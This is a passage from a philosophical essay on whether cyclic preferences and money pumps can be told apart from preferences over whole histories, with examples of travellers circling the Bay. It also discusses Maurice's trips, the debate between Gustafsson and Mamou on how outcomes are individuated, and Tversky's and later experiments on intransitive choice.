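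where the second entry is what she has paid for changes. This is the same contradiction as the one about cities, but a ranking of cities can't produce it here. All three itineraries finish in San Francisco on Sunday night, so someone who cared only about where she was then, and how much money she had, would see no difference between them and would never pay to change. The traveller pays because she ranks histories.

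A commenter under *a confusion about preference orderings* gives a similar example with shirts. Someone who likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar to change shirts every Saturday and Monday, is only paying to wear what he likes that day. But suppose that for next Monday he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He starts with a ticket for a red shirt that day, trades it for a yellow ticket, trades that for a green one, and pays a dollar to get the red ticket back. Having different preferences on different days can't justify this payment, because all three tickets are for the same Monday.

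Foresight doesn't solve the problem either, because the booking office can use the upfront pump. A clerk asks the traveller for 20 dollars to leave her booking for L unchanged. If she declines, he will offer her K for free, and if she declines that, J for free. As at the taxi rank, she can foresee that if she doesn't pay, she will accept K. She prefers L to K by more than 20 dollars, so she pays to keep a booking she already had.

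The cycle is in what she would choose if someone offered her the itineraries two at a time, and the booking office let her make those choices before any of the itineraries began. None of this shows in the weekend itself. She rides round the Bay exactly as she would have if she had booked the lap and never changed it. Only one of the three itineraries happens, and a single journey can't contain a cycle among three.

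### If the changes of booking are part of the history

However, visits to a booking office are events too. If the traveller ranks complete histories, then "the lap after three changes of booking" and "the lap after none" are different items in her ranking, and she could prefer the first. Suppose she doesn't mind which itinerary she gets but enjoys each change as much as she would enjoy 25 dollars. Three changes are then worth 75 dollars to her and cost 60. Her situation is now like that of Byrnes's customer, except that she deals with a clerk instead of a waiter.

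The commenter with the shirts accepts that the argument works only if the agent's choices during the series of trades don't themselves affect which history she prefers. The commenter thinks we can safely assume this about people, who mostly want the shirt or the trip and have no feelings about the tickets. That seems right for most people, though logic doesn't require it.

The commenter also suggests how to exploit an agent that really loves paying to go in circles. The exploiter can offer it choices about whether it gets to do so during some later period. If its preferences among those arrangements are cyclic, he can make it pay for nothing. *On Money-Pump Arguments* goes further and imagines an exploiter who can look into his victim's brain, find out what kind of thing she ranks, and base his offers on that. The essay objects that the victim still decides how to interpret the offers, and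 may regard the whole series of trades as worth having. If the exploiter also controls her interpretation, he can certainly take her money, but only because he controls part of her mind.

Including every offer and refusal in the history does not make cyclic preferences harmless, however. The clerk's upfront pump can end in four ways:

- h₁: she pays 20 dollars and takes the lap.
- h₂: she refuses to pay and accepts the trip to Berkeley.
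- h₃: she refuses twice and accepts the trip to San Jose.
- h₄: she refuses everything and takes the lap with all her money.

Suppose the agent's preferences over complete histories form a cycle, so that she prefers h₁ to h₂, h₂ to h₃, h₃ to h₄, and h₄ to h₁. By backward induction she ends up with h₁, although she prefers h₄ and could have had it by refusing three times. She has therefore paid for nothing by her own ranking of complete histories.

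If we change only her preference between h₁ and h₄, so that she prefers h₁, her ranking from best to worst is h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄. This ranking contains no cycle, and she has got her favourite. In both cases she hands over 20 dollars at the desk. The charge of irrationality depends entirely on how she compares paying for the lap with getting it for free, and her payment doesn't reveal that. Gustafsson would say that the offers she passed through on the way can't by themselves justify preferring h₁, but to say this he needs a rule about when two outcomes are the same.

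### What would show a cycle

For a traveller whose preferences don't change along the way, the two settings differ as follows:

| | If she ranks cities and money | If she ranks whole itineraries |
|---|---|---|
| What is irrational | Preferring B to A, C to B and A to C; paying to come back to a city she could have stayed in | Preferring J to L, K to J and L to K; paying to get back a booking she could have kept |
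| What is allowed | Any consistent ranking of cities and sums of money, including one that makes her move house once and stay | Any single journey, including lap after lap at 50 dollars a ride |
| What would show that she is irrational | Her rides and fares, if she could have stayed for free and would rather have the money | Her choices between the same itineraries in different pairs, together with a preference for paying less; never the journey alone |

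The evidence in the last column includes what she would choose in situations she never faces. A critic argued that Shah's point about histories works less well once we specify everything a system would do in other circumstances. The critic thought we can often do this in practice. Shah agreed that expected-utility maximisation is not vacuous if we have that information.

This is compatible with his own construction, which starts from a complete policy. A policy specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, including those that never happen, and the construction still finds a utility function for it. The information that makes a difference is how the agent would choose between the same outcomes when they come in different combinations. We also have to treat a booking for the lap as the same outcome whether the alternative is San Jose or Berkeley.

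With that information, consistency is a demanding requirement. Three itineraries make three pairs, and if the traveller is never indifferent, her answers can form eight patterns, of which six fit a ranking and two are cycles. Ten itineraries make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3,628,800, or roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking. An agent that answered at random would almost certainly reveal a cycle. But if we see only which of the ten itineraries she takes, any choice fits some ranking.

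Shah did not think his concession changed his conclusion. The only premise of the argument he was attacking is that an AI is intelligent, which provides no information about the AI's other choices. His critic had particular systems in mind, such as a bacterium swimming in search of food, which has to make good use of limited resources. Shah agreed that it is often easy to see what the resources are for a particular system, and that coherence theorems then imply something about how it will behave.

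## When is the last state the same as the first?

The traveller takes three taxis, paying each fare, and ends up in San Francisco, where she began. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo denies that she is back in the same state. She may have got a slight tan on the way, or spent a few minutes editing a blog post. At the very least she is slightly older, she remembers the trip, and the sun has moved. Ngo calls the state she left F and the one she reached F′. He argues that no series of choices can show that someone's preferences over states form a cycle, because each choice is between a different set of states.

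### No state comes up twice

Suppose taxis leave at nine, noon and three, and each ride takes three hours. The traveller always rides.

| Time of choice | If she rides | If she stays |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | San Jose at noon | San Francisco at noon |
| Noon | Berkeley at three | San Jose at three |
| Three | San Francisco at six, after a trip round the Bay | Berkeley at six |

Her choices reveal three preferences among six states, and none of the six appears twice. If we ignore the clock and her memories, she chooses San Jose at nine and rejects it at noon, and links like this create a cycle. If we include the clock and her memories, the San Jose she chose and the San Jose she rejected are different states, so her preferences do not form a cycle. We can assign a value of 1 to each of the three states she chose and 0 to every other state. Riding the full circuit then gives her a total of 3,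 and anything else gives her less. Her behaviour therefore passes Ngo's own test for coherent preferences over states, though he introduced the taxi rides as a case that fails it.

Counting the money as part of the state already made the end of the lap different from the beginning. A refund could undo that difference, but she can't get the nine hours back.

Ngo's argument is about what behaviour can reveal, and it leaves open whether her preferences form a cycle. She may well prefer F to F′, especially if her neck is sore. If so, she has paid 150 dollars to end up in a state she likes less than the one she started in, even though she preferred each step to staying put. The difference between F and F′ excuses her only if she prefers F′ to F by enough to justify the fares.

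In everyday life people ignore such small differences. Ngo imagines someone who refuses an ice cream, then accepts when he offers it again a second later. He would call that incoherent, although the second offer leads to a slightly different state, in which she has an ice cream and remembers refusing it. Hardly anyone would treat two outcomes as different because of the static on a television or the moment when some leaves rustled. But no coherence theorem prevents an agent from caring more about when leaves rustle than about anything else.

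Ngo concludes that the claim that a capable agent will look coherent is informative only if we sort outcomes by the features people find important and leave out any feature that is spread over time. He thinks the standard arguments no longer support the claim once outcomes are sorted this way. Whether he is right depends on whether anyone can justify one way of sorting outcomes over another, which philosophers had debated for decades before his essay.

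### Home, Rome or the mountains

Their usual example is a man named Maurice, and Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, made it the basis of an argument about reason and desire. If Maurice can stay at home or go to Rome, he stays at home. If he can go to Rome or go mountaineering, he goes to Rome. But if he can stay at home or go mountaineering, he goes mountaineering. He seems to have a preference cycle:

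home ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home.

Maurice has an explanation, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out. To stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. Choosing Rome over the mountains only makes him look cultured, and nobody thinks a man cowardly for staying at home when the alternative was Rome. Staying at home is therefore two outcomes for him, and his ranking has four items:

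home-over-Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home-over-mountains.

There is no cycle in this ranking, and it accounts for all three of his choices.

Mamou also retells a case of Amartya Sen's from the same year. A guest may take one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a cycle if the options are described only by fruit, but nobody would tell her to change them. The description of her options also needs to include her manners.

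### When every pattern of choice fits

If Maurice may redescribe his options, so may everyone else. Gustafsson, discussing money pumps, says that if we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, any series of choices would be compatible with a ban on cycles, because some finer description would always remove the violation. He traces the point to the 1955 paper about Mr S. and the three university jobs. Broome raised the same difficulty when he asked, "Where will it all end?", and Mamou calls it the emptiness problem.

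If we describe every option by what the chooser gave up for it, requiring choices to fit a ranking rules nothing out. Maurice's three choices then involve six outcomes: home-over-Rome and Rome-over-home, Rome-over-mountains and mountains-over-Rome, mountains-over-home and home-over-mountains. Each outcome occurs in exactly one choice, as the traveller's states did once we included the time of day, so we can score whatever he picks 1 and whatever he rejects 0. With ten options there are 90 such outcomes, and every pattern of choices fits a ranking, whereas only about one in ten million did when the options kept their plain descriptions.

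Transitivity still applies to Maurice's four-item ranking, but only to preferences he can never act on. For example, it requires him to prefer home-over-Rome to the mountains. Nobody can offer him that choice, because if the mountains are on offer, staying at home is home-over-mountains. Philosophers call a preference practical if someone could face a choice between the two things it compares, and non-practical otherwise. Maurice also prefers home-over-Rome to home-over-mountains, and that preference is non-practical too.

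We may nevertheless learn something about Maurice from his non-practical preferences. James Dreier, whose 1996 paper Mamou discusses, wanted to avoid the emptiness problem without calling any preference irrational in itself. He would ask Maurice whether he chooses the mountains over home because he cares how the two options are related. If Maurice had never noticed that his choices run in a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, Dreier would call him irrational. If Maurice does care, he should be able to imagine staying at home with no mountains on offer, and find that he prefers it to mountaineering.

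Mamou invents two more people to show that this test goes wrong. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but she feels homesick in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Her ranking is Rome-over-mountains, then the mountains, then home, then Rome-over-home. She prefers the mountains to home whatever else is on offer, so she fails Dreier's test, though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Alanis resembles Mauricette except that she also prefers home-over-Rome to the mountains. She passes the test because of this preference, but it doesn't explain her choices. Dreier could extend the test to every relation between every pair of options, but Mamou replies that people would then have to examine a great many impossible choices before they could count as rational.

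### A rule for sameness

Gustafsson has a practical reason to worry about these cases. Suppose Maurice's finer preferences are cyclic because he prefers the mountains even to home-over-Rome. No exploiter can money-pump him, because one of the exchanges would require an impossible choice.

Gustafsson's remedy is a rule for individuating outcomes, that is, for deciding when two outcomes are the same. Under this rule, two final outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

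He adapted the rule from Broome, who would distinguish two outcomes if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. The two rules come apart where someone finds two things so different that she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Sartre's choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country may be like that. If rationality required such a gap, it would permit no preference, and Broome's rule would make the two lives a single outcome. Gustafsson's rule keeps them apart because it doesn't require indifference either. (He argues elsewhere in the book that rational preferences have no gaps, so the difference should not matter on his own view.)

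Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ in what the alternative was and in whether he is a coward. Gustafsson thinks Maurice may rationally care about the cowardice but not about the mere difference in alternatives. Home-over-Rome is then the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward, which can be offered alongside the mountains. For example, if Maurice had climbed the same mountain last month, nobody could attribute his staying at home to fear. If he still prefers the mountains in that case, his practical preferences form a cycle, and an exploiter can charge him for it. If he now prefers to stay at home, his ranking of the four outcomes has no cycle.

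Mamou thinks Broome's rule has the opposite result for Maurice, so that his two ways of staying at home count as the same outcome. Gustafsson and Mamou disagree about whether a rational person may care about cowardice in such a case, and no rule about when outcomes are the same can settle that disagreement.

The rule gives roughly the right results for the traveller's return to San Francisco. She may rationally dislike sunburn, so F′ with a sore neck is a different outcome from F, and probably a worse one. She may also treasure her memories of the Bay, in which case F′ could be worth the fares. If the only differences are the rustling of leaves and the position of the sun, she presumably has to be indifferent, so F′ is the same outcome as F. Even where the rule lets her distinguish F from F′, that doesn't help her if she doesn't care about the difference. The two states then have equal utility,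 so the three rides can't have raised her utility, even though she preferred each one to staying put.

Small differences make it hard to say when two outcomes are the same. Gustafsson considers someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can tell one lump from three. If she must be indifferent wherever she can't taste a difference, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one isn't the same as three. This is impossible because sameness is transitive. Gustafsson answers that she can tell the cups apart indirectly. One lump is noticeably different from two because the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three, and the cup with two does not.

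His answer seems to readmit some very fine distinctions. Nobody can see a few hours' ageing in the traveller's face, but forty years of laps would age it visibly. By the same indirect comparison, each homecoming differs from the one before it, because some later face will look noticeably older than one of the two but not the other. This is only a limited problem for his answer, because a traveller who uses the difference as an excuse must say that she would give up 150 dollars to be a few hours older.

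### Paying for what was free

The rule matters most to Gustafsson's own money pump. The traveller pays the dispatcher because she prefers A-minus, San Francisco with 50 dollars less, to Berkeley. But she might object that this isn't quite what he is selling. He is selling her San Francisco with 50 dollars less when she could have had it for free, and she may like that less than Berkeley. With A-minus* for this more specific outcome, her preferences are

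A ≻ A-minus ≻ C ≻ A-minus*.

She turns the dispatcher down and takes the free ride to Berkeley, so he gets nothing from her. Her preferences among the three cities still form a cycle. A finer description of the options removed Maurice's cycle, but in her case it removes only the dispatcher's profit.

Under Gustafsson's rule, A-minus and A-minus* are the same outcome if rationality requires her to be indifferent between them, and he argues that it does. When the driver has taken her as far as Berkeley and offers to take her home for money, nothing she does can get her to San Francisco with all her money, so that loss is a sunk cost. If she would otherwise prefer to pay and go home, he sees no reason why she should stay in Berkeley merely because she once had the chance to be at home for free.

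At the taxi rank the loss hasn't happened yet, because she can still refuse every offer. Gustafsson answers this by reasoning backward from the later offers. Once she has refused to pay, nobody can exploit her any more, so her dislike of being exploited has no bearing on the free rides, and she would accept Berkeley. She can foresee this, so she knows at the start that she won't keep San Francisco for free. She should therefore treat the chance to do so as a future sunk cost, and compare A-minus with Berkeley as if she had never had that chance.

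This step is less convincing than the one about the driver. The complaint against the traveller is that she paid for something she could have had for free, yet Gustafsson tells her to treat it as something she can't have. He can reply that she could stay for free by refusing each offer as it came, but that this option is lost because she predictably won't. But a person who hates paying for what she could have had for free may hate it simply because she could have refused, even if she predictably wouldn't have.

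We also can't check this by offering her a choice between A-minus and A-minus*. If one of the options leads to a point where she can still have San Francisco for free, then she can already get it for free when she chooses between them. Whichever she takes, she could have had San Francisco for free. Her preference between A-minus and A-minus* is therefore non-practical, like Maurice's preference between his two ways of staying at home.

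To protect the money-pump argument against redescription, Gustafsson restricts what people may rationally prefer. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. The argument therefore does not rest on consistency alone, even though it seemed to.

### What Hume would allow

Many philosophers reject claims of that kind. David Hume wrote in 1740 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. In Broome's terms, a moderate Humean holds that reason forbids no single preference but requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, while an extreme Humean holds that reason allows any pattern of preferences.

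A Humean of either kind will say that the traveller may hate being fleeced for its own sake. Ending up in Berkeley over 50 dollars and her pride may be petty, but to a Humean it is no more irrational than preferring onions to mushrooms. Unless we accept Gustafsson's claim about sunk costs, A-minus and A-minus* remain distinct, so she can answer the dispatcher.

Broome replies that consistency rules out a pattern of choices only if something limits how finely we may divide outcomes, and any such limit makes some preferences irrational in themselves. If moderate Humeans reject any such limit, transitivity constrains only non-practical preferences, and people may choose in any pattern they like. In a passage Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

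Mamou thinks Broome is asking decision theory to do something outside its scope. The theory starts from a description of a decision that is supposed to contain everything the agent cares about, and tests whether her preferences are consistent given that description. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball from an urn, for example, assumes that the gambler cares about the money and not about the beauty of the colour. Maurice can describe his options with three outcomes or with four, but he can't claim that both lists contain exactly what matters to him. His preferences are irrational if the list of three is complete, and consistent if the list of four is correct. Decision theory can't determine which list is right, so Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation for that purpose.

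Mamou applies the same reasoning to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. A disease will kill 600 people unless something is done. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. When the experimenters describe the same programmes by the number of deaths, most people prefer the gamble to the certain death of 400. The usual verdict is that these preferences are inconsistent. Mamou points out that this verdict assumes people care only about the numbers of dead and living, so that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe one outcome.

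Mamou concludes that Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory does not solve the problem of choosing between descriptions. In that theory, the value of a coarse description is the average of the values of the finer ones, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice values staying at home as a brave man at 10, Rome at 8, the mountains at 6 and staying at home as a coward at 2. If he thought himself equally likely to be brave or cowardly in staying, staying at home would be worth (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. But when the alternative is Rome, he is certain not to be a coward, so staying is worth 10, and when the alternative is the mountains, he is certain to be one, so staying is worth 2. He can still say that "home" does not fully describe either offer.

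Mamou's answer keeps moderate Humeanism consistent, but it makes the traveller's irrationality depend on what she cares about. If she cares only about cities and money, her cycle is irrational by a standard that a moderate Humean accepts, given the other premises of the money pump. If she also cares about having paid for what was free, the dispatcher's scheme doesn't show that she is irrational, unless Gustafsson is right that she ought not to care about that. She can't change her account of what she cares about whenever someone tries to exploit her. But a Humean has to accept whatever she does care about, and Mamou concedes that he hasn't ruled out an argument against Humeanism at the stage where someone chooses the description.

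### A record in the state

The choice of description also affects whether a preference counts as one over states or over histories. The traveller who valued each completed lap at 200 dollars had preferences that no ranking of cities and sums of money could represent. Add the number of completed laps, n, to the state, and they become easy to write down:

u(city, money, n) = money + 200n.

If she starts with w dollars and no laps, her first lap raises her utility from w to (w − 150) + 200 = w + 50, while a theft of 150 dollars would lower it to w − 150. Including the lap count in the description of her state distinguishes the two cases without changing anything else about her.

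The length of a "moment" is just as flexible. The commenter who put the logbook example to Byrnes also gave the example of a school day. A pupil who wants to be in history lessons as often as possible treats a whole lesson as a state. A pupil who wants the breaks spread evenly through the day cares about the order of such states, and so about a history of states. But a lesson can also be divided into shorter states, which might be the part on the Iron Age and the part on the twenty-first century. Similarly, an afternoon in San Jose is one entry in the traveller's itinerary, but it can be divided into shorter states too.

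The two kinds of preference still differ despite this flexibility, because someone may be able to change a record without changing what happened. We can tell them apart by asking, as Byrnes does, whether the agent would forge the logbook if it could. The commenter thought that real agents would seldom get the chance, because the world contains too many records for anyone to alter them all consistently and in secret.

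Suppose the traveller records her laps in a notebook, and a false entry costs her c dollars. If she cares only about the entries, a ride round the Bay gains her 50 dollars and a forgery gains her 200 − c, so she will forge whenever c is less than 150. If she cares about the laps themselves, she will never forge, however cheap it is. If c is more than 150, she rides round the Bay and pays the same fares whichever she cares about.

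## How could an observer tell an exploited agent from a satisfied one?

Cora and Laura share taxis round the Bay. Each pays 50 dollars a ride and comes home 150 dollars poorer. Cora's preferences among the cities form a cycle, and she thinks only about the next ride. Laura has no such cycle, but she values a completed lap at 200 dollars and plans the whole trip before she leaves. An observer who writes down every ride and fare will have the same record for both, so he has to change the offers to tell them apart.

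Suppose Cora would pay at most 60 dollars to be in San Jose instead of San Francisco, 90 to be in Berkeley instead of San Jose, and 120 to be in San Francisco instead of Berkeley. She cares only about which city she is in and how much money she has.

### Three tests

| Test | Cora | Laura | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose now between the whole lap for 150 dollars and a day at home | Stays | Goes | Both options leave Cora in San Francisco, one of them with less money. Laura compares a utility of 50 with 0. |
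| 2a. Fares of 55, 85 and 115 dollars | Rides all the way round | Stays | Each fare is below Cora's limit for that ride. The total of 255 is more than a lap is worth to Laura. |
| 2b. Fares of 70, 20 and 20 dollars | Stays | Rides all the way round | The first fare is above Cora's limit. The total is only 110. |
| 2c. Fares of 50, 95 and 50 dollars | Stops in San Jose | Rides all the way round | The second fare is above Cora's limit. The total is 195. |
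| 3. The upfront pump, with Cora now looking ahead | Pays 50 dollars to stay | Refuses | Cora foresees that she would otherwise accept Berkeley. Paying would take Laura from 0 to −50. |

Test 1 works on Cora even though she is short-sighted, because it makes the whole lap the next thing on offer. Her answer shows that she would rather be in the same city with the 150 dollars than without them, the one preference her rides could not show. But if a taxi to San Jose pulls up an hour later, she will still get in. In a variant that measures the difference between Cora and Laura in dollars, the observer gives each of them a free ticket for the lap and offers to buy it back. Laura wants at least 200 dollars for hers, while Cora will sell hers for one dollar.

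In Test 2, the observer learns very little when all three fares rise together. Laura gives up at 67 dollars a ride and Cora at 61, but an observer who didn't know their limits couldn't learn anything from that difference. Moving money from one ride to another is more informative, because Cora cares how the driver divides the total and Laura doesn't.

The driver has to announce the fares in advance. If he surprises Laura with a new fare in Berkeley, after she has already spent 100 dollars, she will pay up to 200 more to get home and complete her lap. She could then spend almost 300 dollars on something worth 200 to her, and the onlooker would mistake her for Cora.

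He could also mistake someone else for Cora. A short-sighted traveller who enjoyed the three rides themselves, and valued them at 60, 90 and 120 dollars, would do exactly what Cora does at every set of fares. Only Test 1 separates them, because the traveller would buy the whole lap for 150 dollars and Cora would not.

In Test 3, a payment is evidence that Cora is being exploited only if she would rather have stayed for free. A refusal is very weak evidence that she isn't, because the short-sighted Cora refuses too.

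### Choices that run in a ring

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a car buyer who behaves like Cora. He means to buy the simplest model for 2,089 dollars. The salesman offers him power steering for another 78, then a radio for 47, then power brakes for 64, and each time the extra seems negligible beside the price of the car. After more such extras, he ends up with a car at 2,593 dollars. If he then compares it with the plain one, in effect taking Test 1 after the fact, he may find that he isn't willing to pay 504 dollars for all the extras together.

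The buyer is imaginary, but Tversky also ran experiments. He made up five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid 5 dollars with a probability of 7/24, and each later gamble lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the probability by 1/24, so that e paid 4 dollars with a probability of 11/24. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc. Tversky expected some of them to have a preference cycle because they would ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but take the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

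Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b in 75 per cent of the trials, b over c in 85 per cent, c over d in 80 per cent and d over e in 85 per cent, but he also chose e over a in 85 per cent. The majority choices of six of the eight students contained at least one cycle, and by Tversky's calculation the result was statistically significant for five of them.

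In a second experiment, 15 students selected from 36 chose between applicants to a college. About 31 per cent of the triples of applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20 per cent expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes waver. None of the students had noticed any cycles in their choices, and a few emphatically denied them and asked to see the record.

Nobody in these experiments paid to go around a cycle. At most, Tversky found cyclic preferences like Cora's, and he doubted that such choices were necessarily irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually does no harm unless somebody designs the options to exploit it, as he had done.

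### Cycles or changes of mind?

Someone's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences are never cyclic. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so on any given day her ranking of the three has no cycle.

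Changing rankings can't explain everything, however. Let P(x, y) be the proportion of times someone chooses x over y. Whenever her ranking at the time puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. The first two must hold together at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1 of the time, so

P(x, z) ≥ P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

For the adviser, the right-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, and she does choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop a third of the time. If she had made each of the first two choices 90 per cent of the time, she would have had to make the third at least 80 per cent of the time.

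Tversky's student falls short of this standard. He took a over c in 70 per cent of the trials and c over e in 60, so he should have taken a over e in at least 30 per cent, or six trials out of 20, but he did so in only three. Chance can produce such a shortfall even when the underlying probabilities satisfy the inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues considered all his shortfalls together and calculated a 34 per cent probability of a discrepancy at least this large. Only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from what changing rankings allow, even though Tversky had picked all eight because they seemed prone to cycles.

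The three psychologists repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student again chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in a set. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly, which is about as many as one would expect by chance.

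This weakens Tversky's evidence considerably, but it doesn't show that people have no cycles. An adviser could have cyclic preferences among the three places every day, with the cycle running one way on two days out of three and the other way on the third. She would produce exactly the same proportions, 20 out of 30 for each pair. To distinguish her from the adviser who picks the nearest place, the student would have to offer all three pairs on the same day. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that some model with intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer their own because it is more parsimonious.

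Other researchers disagree about the old data. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson (2005) compared a different set of models and supported Tversky's conclusion. Birnbaum (2010) devised new tests of the kind of rule Tversky had in mind, under which people ignore a small difference on one feature, and found few people whose choices fitted it.

### Trading against people's answers

Some experimenters have gone further and acted as the exploiter. They usually begin with preference reversal, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic published, a student preferred bet B, which almost always won 400 points, to bet A, which won 1,600 points with a probability of 11/36 and otherwise lost 150. (Each bet is worth about 385 points on average.) Yet he priced A at 550 points and B at 400.

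Lichtenstein took him through the trades. He paid 550 points for A, exchanged it for B, and sold B for 401, which left him with no bet and 149 points fewer. He saw that he was losing money and agreed that his answers were inconsistent. But when she asked which answer he would change, he couldn't find one. He still preferred B to A. He could have lowered his price for A to 399, but he thought that would only make him look rational, because A was worth more to him than that.

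Those trades took place only in conversation, but Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, had participants trade for real money. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, participants whose choices and prices were inconsistent had to trade in circles and lost money each time. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they were still careful when they met new bets.

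This is another way to tell Cora and Laura apart. If Laura is shown her bill for 150 dollars, she will book another lap, because she knew the price and thought it worth paying. Someone who changes her behaviour as soon as she sees the loss probably didn't want what she was paying for. But carrying on doesn't prove that someone is satisfied, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's student stuck to his answers even though he wasn't satisfied with the trades.

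People who change their behaviour after encountering a money pump may have learned to be wary of the experimenter's bets without discovering what they had really preferred. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that explaining money pumps with made-up examples had much the same effect as real losses, and that exposure to a money pump made people put lower prices on long shots in general.

Loomes and colleagues add that people rarely meet such an obvious money pump outside the laboratory, except in a confidence trick. In their own experiment, people traded repeatedly in markets where nobody exploited individual inconsistencies. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decrease. An inconsistency can therefore last a long time if nobody exploits it.

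### A history that fits every result

A defender of Cora can still say that she got what she wanted every time, and no test result can refute this if the defender may add to the history after seeing the result. Perhaps she likes laps that she buys one ride at a time, dislikes laps sold as a package, and enjoys paying dispatchers. If that isn't enough, the defender can attribute to her a utility function that rewards exactly what she did and nothing else.

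But the defence doesn't help an observer predict the result of the next test. Suppose the driver announces fares of 40, 40 and 130 dollars. Cora's limits imply that she will ride to Berkeley and stop there, and Laura's 200 dollars imply that she will stay at home, since the total is 210. The made-to-measure utility function gives no prediction until Cora has chosen. An observer should therefore have the defender write down what Cora values before the offers change.

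### Asking, looking inside and preferring the simpler account

An observer could ask the agent. Dreier, who proposed questioning Maurice about his trips, would ask Cora whether she minds how she came to be in San Francisco. This assumes that she knows the answer and tells the truth. Tversky's interviews suggest that people know some things about their own choices and not others. One student described his choices well, explaining that he went by the prize when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they were far apart. But when asked, he did not think this could make his preferences intransitive. It therefore seems safer to ask Cora what she pays attention to than whether her preferences are consistent. Her answer will also be more reliable if the observer asks before the dispatcher has embarrassed her.

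Byrnes would look at how the agent decides. He has in mind an agent that plans by considering possible courses of action and picking one by some standard, and he treats a preference as part of that process rather than something to infer from behaviour. Cora considers the city she is in, the city on offer and the fare, while Laura considers the whole route and the total fare. If we could inspect the two processes, we wouldn't need the tests. This assumes that we can access and understand the process, and that the agent plans at all. Byrnes points out that in some AI programs, people write the search over plans into the code. A robot that only wiggles its arm has no such search.

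Nobody can read a traveller's code, but Tversky shows that whether a person can have a preference cycle depends on how she compares options. If she scores each option separately and picks the one with the higher score, she can't have a cycle. If she compares options feature by feature and adds up the advantages, she may have one even though she uses all the information. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this method is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if each advantage grows in exact proportion to the difference behind it. The car buyer breaks this condition because he gives almost no weight to 47 or 64 dollars but a great deal to 504 dollars.

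Tversky also expected people to score options separately when they see them one at a time. So before making any offers, an observer could describe each city on its own, from weather to restaurants. If Cora circles because she compares cities feature by feature, she should then circle less often, while Laura should keep riding.

The last remedy is to prefer the simpler account. We can describe Cora more briefly by three limits and a liking for money than by a list of every history she would enjoy, and we can describe Laura even more briefly by 200 dollars a lap. This remedy assumes that the simpler account is more likely to be true and that we can agree on which account is simpler.

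The experiments show how hard the second part can be. Tversky's rule needs little more than a threshold below which differences in chance don't count. Regenwetter and colleagues call the rival model parsimonious because it rules out so many patterns of choice, even though it allows a person any of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles, each with its own probability. They generated 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the model and simulated an experiment with each. None of the simulated results satisfied all the model's inequalities, whereas 23 of the 54 sets of results from their students did.

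A preference for simplicity can also mislead an observer who has little evidence. An observer who preferred the shorter list of Maurice's options would call him irrational, when one question about the mountains might have corrected the mistake.

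## By whose standard is going in circles a loss?

Laura values a lap at 200 dollars and pays 150 for it, so by her own standard she gains 50 dollars. A friend who keeps her accounts counts only the money and sees a loss of 150 dollars. The process that shaped Laura may apply a third standard. Suppose a games company runs a simulation of travellers. It gives each traveller 1,000 dollars each morning and copies them overnight in proportion to the money they have left. Anyone who makes a lap ends the day with 850 dollars, while anyone who stays at home still has 1,000. If half the travellers circle at first, fewer than one in a hundred will do so after 30 days.

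So there are at least three standards by which a lap can be a loss:

| Standard | Cora's lap, compared with a day at home | Laura's lap, compared with a day at home |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own preferences | Worse, since she would rather have the 150 dollars | Better by 50 dollars |
| An observer's measure, here money | 150 dollars worse | 150 dollars worse |
| The score of the process that shapes the agent, here money again | 150 dollars worse | 150 dollars worse |

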